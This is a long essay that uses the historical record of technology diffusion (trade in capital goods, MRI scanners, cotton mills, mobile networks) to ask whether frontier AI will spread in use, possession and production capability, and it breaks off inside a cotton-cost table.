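# Technologies Made in One Place and Used Everywhere: The Historical Record and Compute-Intensive AI

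## What spreads when a technology spreads

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new technology from its inventors to the firms, households and countries that use it. Most countries make few of the technologies they use. Mutreja, Ravikumar and Sposi (2016) found in *Capital Goods Trade, Relative Prices, and Economic Development* that ten countries produce almost 80 percent of the world's capital goods, the machinery and equipment firms use to produce other things. Malawi imported 14 times as much equipment as it made, Greece imported twice as much as it made, and the United States imported just over half as much as it made. The big exporters of equipment are also the countries where most innovation happens, according to Eaton and Kortum in *Trade in capital goods*.

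A country can benefit from importing machines it doesn't make. In Mutreja and colleagues' economic model, removing all barriers to trade in capital goods shrinks the income gap between rich and poor countries from a factor of about 28 to about 17. Part of the gain comes from poor countries making fewer machines and more of the things they are relatively good at making. On this view, a country that can buy turbines loses little by never learning to build them.

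It is less clear whether this can also hold for frontier AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, and building one takes very large amounts of computing and capital. WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a chapter from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reports that people in virtually every country had tried ChatGPT within days of its release in November 2022. But a person can try ChatGPT without owning any part of it or knowing how to make it, so the answer depends a good deal on whether "spread" refers to use, ownership or the knowledge needed to build the technology.

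### Use, possession and production capability

WIPO separates the spread of a technology from the spread of the know-how behind it. A farmer can apply a new fertilizer without understanding its chemistry, but a company that buys advanced robots also has to learn to program and maintain them. For AI, it helps to distinguish use, possession, and production capability. *Use* means getting a technology's output or service, whoever owns and runs it. *Possession* means holding a working copy that the supplier cannot switch off. *Production capability* means being able to make a comparable technology oneself.

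A hospital that buys an MRI scanner, which images the inside of the body with a strong magnet, can scan patients from the day it is installed. How long the hospital can keep using it depends on repairs. Jones, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Low field, high impact*, put the ten-year cost of owning a standard scanner at many times its purchase price, and they single out the manufacturers' maintenance contracts as perhaps the most crippling part. Scanners often reach hospitals in poorer countries with a short support package. When it runs out and the hospital cannot pay for another, the scanner ends up in what Jones and colleagues call a "medical equipment graveyard". *Looking towards the future of MRI in Africa* describes clinics whose scanners stopped working soon after delivery, with no local engineer to fix them.

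Rich hospitals have a similar problem. Carey, in *Right-to-repair battle heats up in North Carolina*, reports that manufacturers put software locks on scanners that keep outside technicians from reading error logs and other data they need for a repair. The manufacturers' trade association answers that independent repairers do not have to follow US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, and that the manufacturers' own technicians can use the software more safely. The FDA concluded in 2018 that many independent repairers do safe, high-quality work. An advocacy group has since surveyed 107 technicians and managers, and about 83 percent said that repair barriers lengthen equipment downtime at least "somewhat frequently", according to Iversen (2026), in *HTM survey links medical device repair restrictions with care delays*. A small survey by a campaigning organisation is weak evidence about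 how often this happens. But even occasional cases show that a hospital can legally own a machine and still need the maker's cooperation to keep it running, which means it has only part of possession in the sense used here.

In September 2022 a team from the Netherlands and Paraguay went to Mbarara University of Science and Technology in Uganda to find out how far a hospital could get in building its own MRI scanner. Obungoloch, Muhumuza and colleagues (2023) describe the result in *On-site construction of a point-of-care low-field MRI system in Africa*. A crate of about 325 kilograms, flown in from the Netherlands, held everything from the tools to more than 4,000 small magnets. Four instructors and six people with no training in the work sorted the magnets, pressed them into plastic rings, aligned the rings on brass rods, wound the coils and tested the system. They had a first image about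 11 days after the crate was delivered.

The machine has a magnetic field of 50 millitesla, a thirtieth of the 1.5 tesla of a common hospital scanner, and is designed for the narrow purpose of planning treatment for infants with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. The designs, magnets and electronics came from abroad, partly because the visitors had only two weeks. The Ugandan team learned to assemble the scanner and came to understand it fairly well, but was still some way from being able to make a comparable one from scratch. *In Vivo Imaging With a Low-Cost MRI Scanner and Cloud Data Processing* (Guallart-Naval, Asiimwe and colleagues, 2026) describes an upgrade to a scanner of this type at the same university. The researchers got usable brain images from it, but they corrected the distortions on remote processors, over the internet. The university could assemble and repair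 the scanner but still relied on somebody else's computers to process its images.

### The same hospital with an AI model

Suppose the hospital now wants a language model to draft discharge letters. A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. *Training* sets these numbers. Computers run a huge amount of text through the model and keep adjusting the numbers so that the model predicts the text better. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer a request. *Compute* is the computing work that training or inference takes, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

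By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and inference takes about two operations per parameter for every token the model handles. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 30 billion times the 2 × 10¹⁴ needed for a letter of a thousand tokens.

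The simplest way for the hospital to get its letters is *hosted access*. The model stays on the supplier's computers, so the hospital uses it without having a copy. The hospital sends the patient's record over the internet and receives a draft.

Alternatively, the hospital can download an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published the parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the model in the example fills about 200 gigabytes, so the hospital needs powerful hardware and someone to maintain it, but no supplier can switch the model off. The hospital can also fine-tune the model by training it a little further on the hospital's own letters, which is the nearest equivalent to repairing its own scanner. It has more complete control over the model than owners have over many scanners, and this worries safety researchers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*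 (2026) warns that anyone who downloads such a model can trivially disable external safeguards, such as content filters, and tamper with the model itself. Open-weight models also trail the best hosted ones, by several months according to an estimate cited in the same paper.

However, the hospital learns little from the parameters about how to produce them. An engineer who takes a scanner apart can see how the magnets are arranged, but the parameters are a very long list of numbers, and developers who publish them usually withhold the training data and much of the method.

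Training its own model would give the hospital production capability if the model were comparable to the ones on sale. Plenty of organisations can afford to train a small model, but whether it is comparable depends on the job. As with the scanner in Mbarara, a weak model may be adequate for one job and useless for another, and whether discharge letters need a frontier model is an empirical question. Even a hospital that trains its own model will almost certainly do so on chips bought or rented from someone else.

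### Why few would make it and many would use it

Costs are split as unevenly as compute. A *fixed cost* is one the producer pays once per model, however many people use it, mainly for training and researchers' salaries. A *marginal cost* is the cost of producing one more answer, mainly chip time and electricity. If the fixed cost is F, the marginal cost is c and the producer sells q answers, the average cost of an answer is F/q + c.

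Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and one cent to run for each answer. A company that sells 100 billion answers has an average cost of two cents per answer. A rival with an equally good model but a tenth of the customers has an average cost of eleven cents. If both charge five cents, the larger company makes a profit of $3 billion and the rival loses $600 million. The rival needs more customers to lower its average cost, but it cannot easily win them if it charges the eleven cents it needs to break even.

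*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) analyses these costs and concludes that the market tends strongly towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve everybody more cheaply than several could. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also notes that the average cost per user falls as a system gains users, and that only a few companies can afford to train the most expensive models.

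The low marginal cost also encourages wider use, because once the model exists, its maker gains from every customer, in any country, who will pay more than a cent per answer. Each new MRI scanner, by contrast, needs its own magnet, room and service contract. Jones and colleagues report that in 2018, 16 West African countries had 84 scanners between them, or about 1.1 for every 5 million people, against roughly 196 for every 5 million in the United States. The cost of each machine is only one reason for that gap, but supplying a hosted model to another country involves no closely comparable cost.

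The arithmetic favours a small number of producers, but that could mean one, five or twenty. Better models displace a frontier model within months, so a company that wants to stay at the frontier must keep paying the fixed cost, and rivals get a new chance with each round. Each answer costs little to produce, but the total cost of inference is substantial because billions of answers a day occupy a great many chips. A government may also pay for a model that would never earn its money back.

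### A machine that is sold and a service that is hosted

Buyers of cotton machinery, airliners and most of the other equipment in the trade figures receive a physical object, and the seller's leverage over that object fades, though this may take years where spare parts or software updates matter. A manufacturer in a dispute with a hospital, for example, can refuse to sell it another scanner or send parts, but the scanner the hospital already has keeps working for as long as somebody can maintain it.

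The supplier of a hosted model keeps its leverage over customers for as long as they use it. It can withdraw the service within hours, raise the price, or put a different model behind the same name. Every request passes through the supplier's computers, so it can also monitor use, though what it may record or read depends on the contract and the law. The closest older parallel is probably imported electricity, which the exporter can also cut off or reprice, but the exporter learns very little about its customers' thinking.

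Hosted access is sometimes better than possession. A hospital with no engineers gets more from a hosted service that somebody else maintains than from a machine that breaks in its second year. The supplier's ability to monitor use can also be defended, because a company that sees requests can refuse the dangerous ones, and nobody can do that for a model running on a stranger's hardware. Scanner manufacturers make roughly the same argument for their software locks, but with AI the stakes are larger and the argument has so far been tested less.

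### Three expectations

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Computing hardware is about as concentrated. According to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the United States received roughly 72 percent of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026, and China 10 percent. By comparison, ten countries together made almost 80 percent of capital goods. AI looks more concentrated, although the comparison is inexact because the AI figures measure installed capacity and the capital goods figure measures factory output.

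Some nonetheless expect AI to spread as earlier technologies did. New technologies have been reaching other countries faster and faster, and WIPO thinks generative AI may follow recent mobile networks, for which the gap in use between rich and poor countries has begun to narrow. A stronger version of this expectation is that production will spread too, as engineers change jobs, methods leak or are published, costs fall, and followers learn to make what they used to buy. Production of the CT scanner, which builds up images from X-rays, spread this way at first. *How CT happened* recounts that some 20 companies entered the business early on, several of them start-ups with little or no knowledge of medical imaging.

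The later history of the CT scanner partly supports the view that capability will stay concentrated. By the late 1970s firms were leaving the market, and in 1980 even EMI, the British company that had invented the machine, sold its scanner business. Learning to make a CT scanner was evidently easier than selling enough of them. Those who expect concentration in AI point to its high fixed costs and to how few places have the chips and the researchers. If they are right, people elsewhere will have weaker models, or will get good ones late. *AI and the Economy* (2026) points out that innovation has historically lowered barriers to entry in some markets and entrenched large firms in others, and that AI shows both tendencies.

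Use may also spread while control does not. People everywhere may then have excellent models, and the problem would be who can change or withdraw them. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026) reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, while the United States and China largely control the infrastructure. Vashistha (2026) argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how the technology is built, tested and governed. Other governments are manoeuvring between an American and a Chinese bloc, and experts in AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs* (2026) think their freedom to choose may be narrowing.

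These expectations overlap, and counting users cannot show which is right, because AI would have a great many users both if it spread like earlier technologies and if the worry about control were justified. Whether capability stays concentrated depends on how much money and time a follower needs to reach a given level of performance. Whether the worry about control is justified depends more on whether users have good substitutes. A hospital that loses its hosted model has not lost much if, within a week, it has an open-weight model that drafts equally good letters. If the open model is much worse, or the hospital cannot get the chips to run it, the supplier can change how the hospital works by withdrawing the hosted model.

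## Two centuries of adoption and trade records

For some technologies, counts by country go back to the late eighteenth century. Economists have used these counts of spindles, telephones, tractors and computers to estimate how long technologies took to reach other countries and how much people there then used them. Much of this work draws on CHAT, the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology dataset, in which the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn collected figures on 104 technologies in 161 countries. Trade statistics are also useful, because most countries import their machines.

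### Estimating when a technology arrived

A simple measure of a country's delay is how many years after the leading country it reached the same level of adoption. WIPO gives the example of Vietnam, which in 1994 had as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1980. The 14-year gap could mean that computers reached Vietnam late, or that they arrived early but few people bought them.

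Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated the *adoption lag*, the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a country. They used each country's *diffusion curve*, which plots the amount of the technology each year, relative to the size of the economy, on a logarithmic scale. The curve rises steeply once the technology arrives and then flattens. Curves for different countries have roughly the same shape, but some start later and some lie lower. The horizontal shift between curves gives the difference in adoption lag.

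Leaving out the terms for income, the curve is approximately

log of use = a + ct + b ln(t − τ − D)

where t is the current year, τ the year of invention and D the adoption lag. The height a differs between countries, while b and c are the same everywhere for a given technology. The expression in brackets is the number of years since the technology arrived, and the slope of that last term is b divided by those years.

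If a technology invented in 1900 reached one country in 1905 and another in 1945, then in 1950 the last term adds b/45 a year to the first country's curve and b/5 to the second's, nine times as much. So a researcher can estimate when adoption began from how quickly the curve is flattening, even if nobody recorded the arrival of the first machine.

Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that newer technologies spread faster than older ones. They also estimated that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

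The method needs data from the years when the curve was still bending. A series that starts later is nearly straight, and many different arrival dates for the technology fit it equally well. In a later study with the same approach, about a third of the estimates were discarded because they were too imprecise or put a technology's arrival well before its invention. The method also assumes that curves bend the same way in every country. When the researchers let each country have its own curvature, they could not reject a common shape in 94 percent of cases.

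### Shorter lags, lower use

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017), the later study, covered 25 technologies from CHAT in 139 countries and used the height of each curve as well as its horizontal position. Long after a technology has arrived, the logarithm barely grows and the countries' curves run almost parallel. The vertical distance that remains between them, after adjustments for income and for the late start, is the difference in *intensity of use*, which combines how many producers use a technology with how much of it each of them uses. Comin and Mestieri measured this difference against the average of 17 countries they classed as Western, including Japan.

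The average adoption lag for these technologies is 42 years, ranging from 130 years for the cotton-spinning spindle to six for the internet. Lags shrank everywhere, but faster outside the West. According to the fitted trends, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a typical Western country and 79 years to reach a typical country elsewhere. For a technology invented in 1983, the date used for the internet, the figures are about 11 and 14 years, so the gap between the two groups fell from about four decades to three years.

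The gap in intensity of use, by contrast, widened. The fitted trend puts non-Western countries at 55 percent of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 and at 24 percent for one invented in 1983. Comin and Mestieri give a non-Western average of 47 percent, but it is based on a mean that includes Western countries. Without those countries, the same estimates imply about 36 percent.

These gaps in use could explain much of the gap in income. Western incomes were 1.9 times the rest of the world's in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimated lags and intensities into a growth model, it reproduced about three quarters of that increase. With intensity held at its pre-industrial level, the model's relative incomes were almost the same in 2000 as in 1820. In the model, late arrival accounts for about half of the nineteenth-century divergence. In the twentieth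 century, lags were converging, and poor countries fell further behind because they made less use of the technologies that had arrived.

It is fairly certain that intensity is low outside the West, but less certain that it keeps falling with each new technology. The year of invention explains only about a tenth of the variation in non-Western intensity. Averaged over all countries in the sample, intensity is 83 percent of the Western level for spindles, 27 percent for cars and 55 percent for personal computers, so the gap is wider for cars than for personal computers, which came almost a century later. Much of the decline looks like a single step between the technologies of the early industrial revolution and those that followed. However, Comin and Mestieri tested a single break around 1860 and found that a steady decline fits somewhat better. Even so, it would be rash to assume that the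 decline will continue with AI.

They also did not try to explain why intensity diverged, though they mention several things that could limit use after a technology arrives, such as a lack of roads for cars, poor access to credit, and interest groups that get governments to restrict a rival technology.

### Mobile networks as the exception

WIPO repeated the exercise in 2026 with 31 technologies, again in 139 countries. It added electric cars, solar power, wind power, and 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. The overall averages hardly changed. The average lag is 41 years, and WIPO puts the intensity of use in developing economies at 53 percent of the level in advanced ones, but that mean again includes the rich countries. Without them, it is about 43 percent.

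WIPO also finds that the gap in use widened for technologies invented before 1990, though more slowly than in the earlier study. For those invented after 1990, the trend reverses, and intensity of use in developing economies rises by about 1.2 percent for each later year of invention. The table shows some of WIPO's estimates, averaged over all countries in the sample.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Average intensity (advanced economies = 100) |
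|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 117 | 86 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 74 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 43 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44 |
| 2G network | 1991 | 8 | 110 |
| 3G network | 2001 | 7 | 98 |
| 4G network | 2009 | 2 | 135 |

The reversal depends entirely on the last three rows, because WIPO's sample has no other technology from after 1990. It also depends on how adoption is measured. The data count machines for computers, but for mobile networks they count the people who live within reach of a signal. Someone who lives near a mast but can't afford a phone is counted the same as someone who streams video all day. Coverage also cannot exceed the whole population, so once rich countries reach that limit, poor countries will appear to catch up whatever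 happens to actual use. WIPO's separate estimate for mobile phones themselves is still 43 percent.

The short lags for mobile networks have a similar problem. WIPO dates 2G, 3G and 4G from their commercial launch, but solar power from the first silicon cell at Bell Labs in 1954 and electric cars from a General Motors prototype in 1973. The lags for solar power and electric cars therefore include the decades in which hardly anyone could buy the product. The two-year lag for 4G would be longer if WIPO had dated it from its first laboratory demonstration.

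Some of the difference between the two studies comes from WIPO's re-estimation, which changed the figures for several old technologies, rather than from the new technologies. The number of countries with usable estimates for fertiliser fell from 92 to 20, for example, and the average intensity for tractors rose from 30 percent to 57 percent. These changes probably help explain why WIPO finds a slower divergence before 1990.

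Still, part of the convergence is probably real. Countries with few telephone lines could go straight to mobile networks, which WIPO calls leapfrogging. An operator that already has masts and customers can also upgrade to the next generation fairly cheaply. The older series may also understate recent progress, because they come from a dataset published in 2009 and miss most of the years in which cheap smartphones spread.

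Like a new mobile network generation, a hosted AI model reaches people through phones and connections they already have. This makes a very short lag plausible, and chatbots did reach almost every country within days. But a chatbot's availability in a country is equivalent to mobile coverage, which measures whether people can use a network and not how much they use it. The internet is probably a closer comparison. It arrived within six years on average, and a wide gap in its use remains.

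### Where innovations come from

CHAT records where people used a technology. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, studied where technologies originated. They used language models to select the English Wikipedia's science and technology articles that were about technological innovations, and to record when and where each innovation first worked. Their list contains 54,079 innovations, starting with prehistoric hunting weapons and running through the end of 1999.

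Over the last three centuries, one or two countries at a time produced half of the world's innovations with less than a tenth of the world's population. The United Kingdom's share reached roughly one half around 1800, and the United States had about seven tenths by 1990. Income is much more evenly spread. Buera and colleagues measure the spread with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which has stayed around two for innovations per person and below one for income per person. Between 1950 and 2000, income per person rose about elevenfold in Japan and sixfold in China, although neither country produced many innovations for its size.

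An English-language encyclopedia might well give too much credit to English-speaking countries, and those happen to be the leaders on this list. Buera and colleagues checked for this in two ways, both using patent applications:

- They ranked countries by innovations per person and by patent applications per person for 1970 to 1999. The two rankings agree well, and English-speaking countries do not have systematically more Wikipedia innovations than their patents would predict.
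- They counted Wikipedia innovations per thousand patent applications in nine major countries from 1960 to 1999. The ratio for the United Kingdom is similar to those for France, Germany and Italy. The American ratio is higher, though Italy and the Netherlands sometimes exceed it.

These checks are reassuring about the late twentieth century, but they start in 1960, so they cannot test the period of British leadership. They are also weakest for the United States, whose ratio is high. The researchers assign each patent to the country where it was filed, and foreign companies often file in the United States, which inflates the American patent count and could hide some bias. But the bias would have to be very large to overturn the main finding. If Wikipedia covered American innovations twice as readily as everyone else's, halving the count of American innovations to correct for this would still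 leave the United States with about 54 percent of the total in 1990.

Innovation is more concentrated than income, which suggests that countries benefit from inventions made elsewhere. Consistent with this, Buera and colleagues find that when the leading country innovates more, incomes in other countries grow faster over the following decade. This relationship was stronger in the twentieth century than before, while the link between a country's own innovations and its later growth weakened. The poorest quarter of countries gained less from the leader's innovations than the richest quarter.

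One model of what holds countries back includes two kinds of barrier. Barriers to adoption delay a country's producers in using foreign ideas, and barriers to research spillovers delay its researchers in building on them. The model expresses each barrier as the chance that a foreign idea not yet available in a country becomes available there within a decade. If that chance is 90 percent, nearly every idea arrives within twenty years, but if it is 5 percent, only about 23 percent arrive within fifty years.

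The estimates come from 63 countries between 1500 and 1999. In most countries, ideas from abroad reach producers faster than they reach researchers. The United States is an extreme case, with a chance of about 91 percent that such an idea reaches producers and only 5 percent that it reaches researchers, which in the model means that American researchers built mostly on American work. By 1900, differences in access to the world's technology explain almost nine tenths of the variation in income per person.

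Buera and colleagues then removed each barrier in turn. Without barriers to adoption, average income per person in 1990 would have been about 2.6 times as high, with enormous gains in isolated economies such as Zambia and Uganda and almost none in the United States. Without barriers to research spillovers, average income would have been about 2.5 times as high, with similar proportional gains everywhere. Adoption barriers therefore account for much more of the income gap between rich and poor countries.

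I would be wrong to read these as measurements of actual barriers, since no customs record or licence refusal went into them.

The researchers inferred each country's barriers to foreign ideas from how quickly its income responded to bursts of innovation abroad. They assumed that these barriers stayed the same for five centuries, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for countries such as the growth miracles, which opened up to foreign ideas. The twentyfold gain for Zambia is therefore best taken as an indication of the direction of the effect, not its size. The underlying pattern of countries becoming rich without inventing much is a more solid finding.

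### Buying the machines

Many inventions reach other countries inside machines, and machine production is concentrated in fewer countries than economic output as a whole. According to Mutreja and colleagues, ten countries account for 80 percent of the world's capital goods production, while sixteen account for 80 percent of its GDP. In a sample Mutreja examined, seven countries made 78.3 percent of the world's equipment.

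When a country imports its machines, their price relative to other goods affects how productive it can be. A farm will probably do without a tractor that costs as much as ten years of its harvest. Eaton and Kortum attributed about 25 percent of the differences in productivity between countries to the relative price of equipment, and about half of that, or roughly an eighth of the total, to barriers to trade in equipment.

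Economists disagree about whether equipment costs more in poor countries. Eaton and Kortum inferred from trade flows that it does, but Mutreja and colleagues object that in price surveys, machines cost about the same everywhere. Equipment is relatively expensive in poor countries because consumer goods and services are cheap there, so a buyer has to give up more of them to pay for it. An AI subscription with a single worldwide dollar price would be expensive in the same sense, as are the chips that run AI models, which are also capital goods.

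The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Mutreja and colleagues expect free trade in capital goods to cut the income gap by 40 percent, but the cut is only 12 percent if they count just the extra machinery and ignore the gains from making better use of a country's resources. In an earlier model by the economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow, free trade in capital goods did not narrow the differences in investment rates.

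A few countries have changed their policies sharply enough to offer a rough test of the theory. Mutreja and colleagues point to India, which lowered its barriers to imported equipment in the 1990s. The relative price of capital fell by 20 percent between 1990 and 2005, and the investment rate rose by half. Argentina restricted such imports after the Great Depression, and from the late 1930s to the late 1940s the relative price of capital doubled while investment declined. Both cases fit the theory, but India carried out many other reforms in the same years, and Argentina's figures include the years of the Second World War.

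Even when imports are cheap, a country may not buy the most advanced machines. Most countries have no direct counts of installed equipment, so in *Importing Technology*, Caselli and Wilson (2003) used equipment imports as a stand-in and divided them into nine types. The mix varies enormously between countries, with poorer countries importing proportionally more metal products and non-electrical machinery, and richer countries more computers, electrical and communications equipment, and professional instruments.

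Caselli and Wilson explain a country's mix of equipment by its other endowments. Equipment from research-intensive industries tends to be worth more where workers have more schooling and the law protects property. Their estimates imply that for a country with average endowments, a dollar spent on computers was less productive than a dollar spent on hand tools and general hardware. The role of schooling is uncertain, though, because it is clear in their basic comparison of about 40 countries but mostly disappears when they use their preferred method and add further controls.

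This may explain the low intensity of use that Comin and Mestieri found. A country can import its first computers within a few years, but it will not buy many until it has people who can use them and firms that can profit from them. Hosted AI removes some of these requirements because the supplier maintains the hardware, and it may replace some of the missing skills. A clinic or a small firm would still need reliable electricity, an internet connection and records that a model can read.

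### What the records leave out

The technologies in these studies are mostly successes. Comin and Mestieri selected 25 of the 104 technologies in CHAT because they had data from both rich and poor countries and from the early years of diffusion, then assumed that these 25 were representative. Buera and colleagues excluded proposals that never led to a working version. The country samples also favor places that adopted the technology. A country that never took up a technology has no diffusion curve and therefore no lag, so the average lag of 42 years covers only countries where a technology arrived. The estimates for heart surgery cover only 16 countries. The records therefore probably make the spread of technology look faster and more complete than it was. This matters less for AI than it would for an untried invention, since people in most countries already use AI.

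The adoption data also measure use and contain little information about the ability to produce. CHAT counts, for example, tons of steel from electric furnaces and the number of computers in a country. A country that imported every furnace gets the same entry as one that built its own. Trade statistics do record where equipment comes from, but a country that imports its turbines may be unable to make them or may find it cheaper to buy them. Buera and colleagues separate adoption from research, but they recorded where an innovation first worked, not who later learned to manufacture it. These averages would look much the same even if countries had caught up in use over two centuries while the ability to make the machines had not spread.

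Buyers could keep using most of the technologies in the records after a dispute with the seller. The telegraph, the telephone, electricity and the internet are services, but the exchanges, power stations and cables that a country relied on were largely on its own territory, where its government could take them over if necessary. The long-run data contain very few cases in which a foreign supplier could have ended a technology's use across a whole country within hours. The data support the expectation that hosted AI will arrive quickly almost everywhere, but they contain almost no evidence about whether people will be able to keep using it when a supplier wants them to stop.

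## Cases where other countries learned to make the technology

Histories of single industries show who learned to make a technology, which records of use do not. Two of the best documented industries are cotton spinning, which Britain mechanised in the late eighteenth century, and synthetic dyes, which German firms dominated before the First World War. Other countries became producers in both. Many had their first cotton mills within a few decades of Britain's, but in 1910 most still could not compete with British mills outside their own protected markets.

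### Bans, smugglers and emigrants

Parliament tried to keep the technology at home. Kelly and O'Rourke (2023), in *Industrial policy on the frontier*, date the first export ban to 1696. It covered only stocking frames, knitting machines with more than 2,000 parts. An act of 1719 forbade skilled workers to emigrate, another in 1750 banned the export of tools for making cotton and linen, and a stricter one in 1781 covered all textile machinery, including models and plans. Parliament let skilled workers leave from 1824 and lifted the last restrictions on machinery in 1843. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, cites the acts that confirm these two dates, though some histories give 1825 for workers and 1842 for machinery.

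Many machines and skilled workers left despite the bans. A smuggler could hide machine parts among other goods, pass them off as components of something legal, or bribe a customs officer, and a skilled worker who left his tools behind looked like any other traveller. William Gladstone, then President of the Board of Trade, said in an 1843 speech recorded in Hansard, the report of parliamentary debates, that customs officers could often seize only some of a machine's parts. Because nobody else wanted an incomplete machine, the owners could buy the seized parts back for a nominal sum and export them. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post based on Jeremy's research, adds that smugglers could buy insurance against discovery.

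Still, Gladstone said that foreign manufacturers who relied on smuggled machines had paid 50 percent more for them than their British competitors paid. The ban was in effect a tax on foreign mills, and it encouraged foreigners to make the machines themselves. Belgian exports of machinery grew from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, although 1838 was an unusually speculative year. According to a petition from British machine makers, workshops in Zurich gave up making cotton machinery once Britain relaxed the ban and Lancashire firms could compete with them. Gladstone and the petitioners wanted the law repealed, so they had reason to choose examples like these. But customs officials had been calling the law unenforceable since 1824.

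Machines were of little use without people who could build and run them. About 2,000 British artisans had moved to the European continent by 1825 despite the ban, according to *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (Clark, 1987). Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English mill, left for the United States in 1789 and helped rebuild the mill's machinery in Rhode Island, largely from memory. In Toulouse, the entrepreneur François Bernard Boyer-Fonfrède recruited 12 engineers from Britain to build a six-storey mill. When they had finished, a firm in Aix hired three of them and a firm in Gironde hired another, so their knowledge also spread within France.

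Britain's first modern spinning factory dates from 1771. France had one by 1778, the Ruhr by 1784, the United States by 1791, Russia by 1793 and India by 1817. These lags are much shorter than the average of more than a century that Comin and Mestieri estimated for spindles, because their average also includes the many countries that adopted them late.

### Nine years without cheap British yarn

Having a mill did not make a country competitive. The French government had paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders and subsidised the machines they sold, but in 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies (early machines that spun several threads at once), compared with about 18,000 in Britain. When Napoleon closed the continent to British goods in 1806, machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London. French spinners blamed British competition for their difficulties.

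The blockade allowed a test of whether they were right. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018) treats it as a natural experiment, an event that affects some places more than others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. British goods kept arriving, but by different routes. French control was tight along the Channel and the North Sea, but the British navy controlled the Mediterranean. From 1808, a revolt against French rule also opened Spain to British trade. Yarn that had crossed the Channel now reached northern France by long and expensive detours, while the route to the south changed much less.

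Juhász's 2015 draft of the paper describes the calculation in detail. She collected shipping records to work out the shortest route from London to each French department, or administrative district, before and during the wars. Transport by sea was cheap, so she counted a kilometre at sea as 0.15 kilometres on land. On this measure, the average distance to London rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. She then compared 88 departments in 1803 and 1812 using the equation

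spindles per 1,000 people = department effect + year effect + γ ln(distance to London)

The department effect controls for permanent differences between departments, and the year effect controls for changes common to the whole empire. Juhász's basic estimate of γ is about 33, so doubling the distance added roughly 23 spindles per 1,000 people. A department at the 75th percentile of the increase in distance gained more spindles than one at the 25th, by an amount about equal to the average department's entire capacity in 1812.

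Many other things happened in France during those years, so Juhász looked for signs that something else was responsible. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which depended less on trade with Britain, did not grow more in the protected departments. Cotton spinning had grown slightly faster in those departments before the blockade, but the difference disappeared once she accounted for how close they were to large towns. Access to coal or fast-flowing streams did not explain the result either. At least in the first years of the wars, most of the growth came from new firms rather than old ones expanding.

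The advantage also lasted. Each additional spindle a department had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. French cotton exports grew after the wars, even relative to British exports. This is good evidence that some French regions became lasting producers because they had a period without cheap imports. It is weaker evidence about how France as a whole would have done without the blockade, since the comparison is only between French departments.

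French spinners also remained far behind. *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* (Pseudoerasmus 2016), a post by a pseudonymous writer on economic history, quotes figures showing that a French cotton spinner in the late 1850s produced about 40 percent as much as a British one. British spinners had reached the French level around 1830. French yarn and cloth cost about 25 percent more than British, although French wages were more than a third lower. Tariffs protected the French industry at home. Half a century after the blockade, France could make cotton yarn and cloth, but its output per spinner was almost thirty years behind Britain's.

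### Complete mills and idle hands

Once exports were legal, Lancashire engineering firms such as Platt Brothers of Oldham sold foreigners nearly everything they needed to start a mill. The firms could supply the machines, manuals giving their proper speeds, mechanics to install them and managers to run the mill. Clark reports that even the stones under the machines in the first Indian mills came from Britain. In 1895, 27 of Bombay's 55 mill managers were British.

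If getting the technology had been the main obstacle, cheap labour should have given the new mills an enormous advantage. Clark calculated the cost of turning raw cotton into cloth in each country around 1910, first as if its mills had used as many workers per machine as English ones, and then with the actual number. To combine spinning and weaving, he converted spindles into an equivalent number of looms, based on how many workers each needed in Britain. The table shows some of his figures.

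| Country or region | Weekly wage | Machines per worker (in looms) | Cost with English staffing (England = 1.00) | Cost with actual staffing (England = 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England | $8.80 | 2.97 | 1.59 | 1.25 |
| England | $5.00 | 2.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Germany | $3.80 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| France | $3.70 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 1.33 |
| Japan | $0.80 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| India | $0.78 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
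| China | $0.54 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

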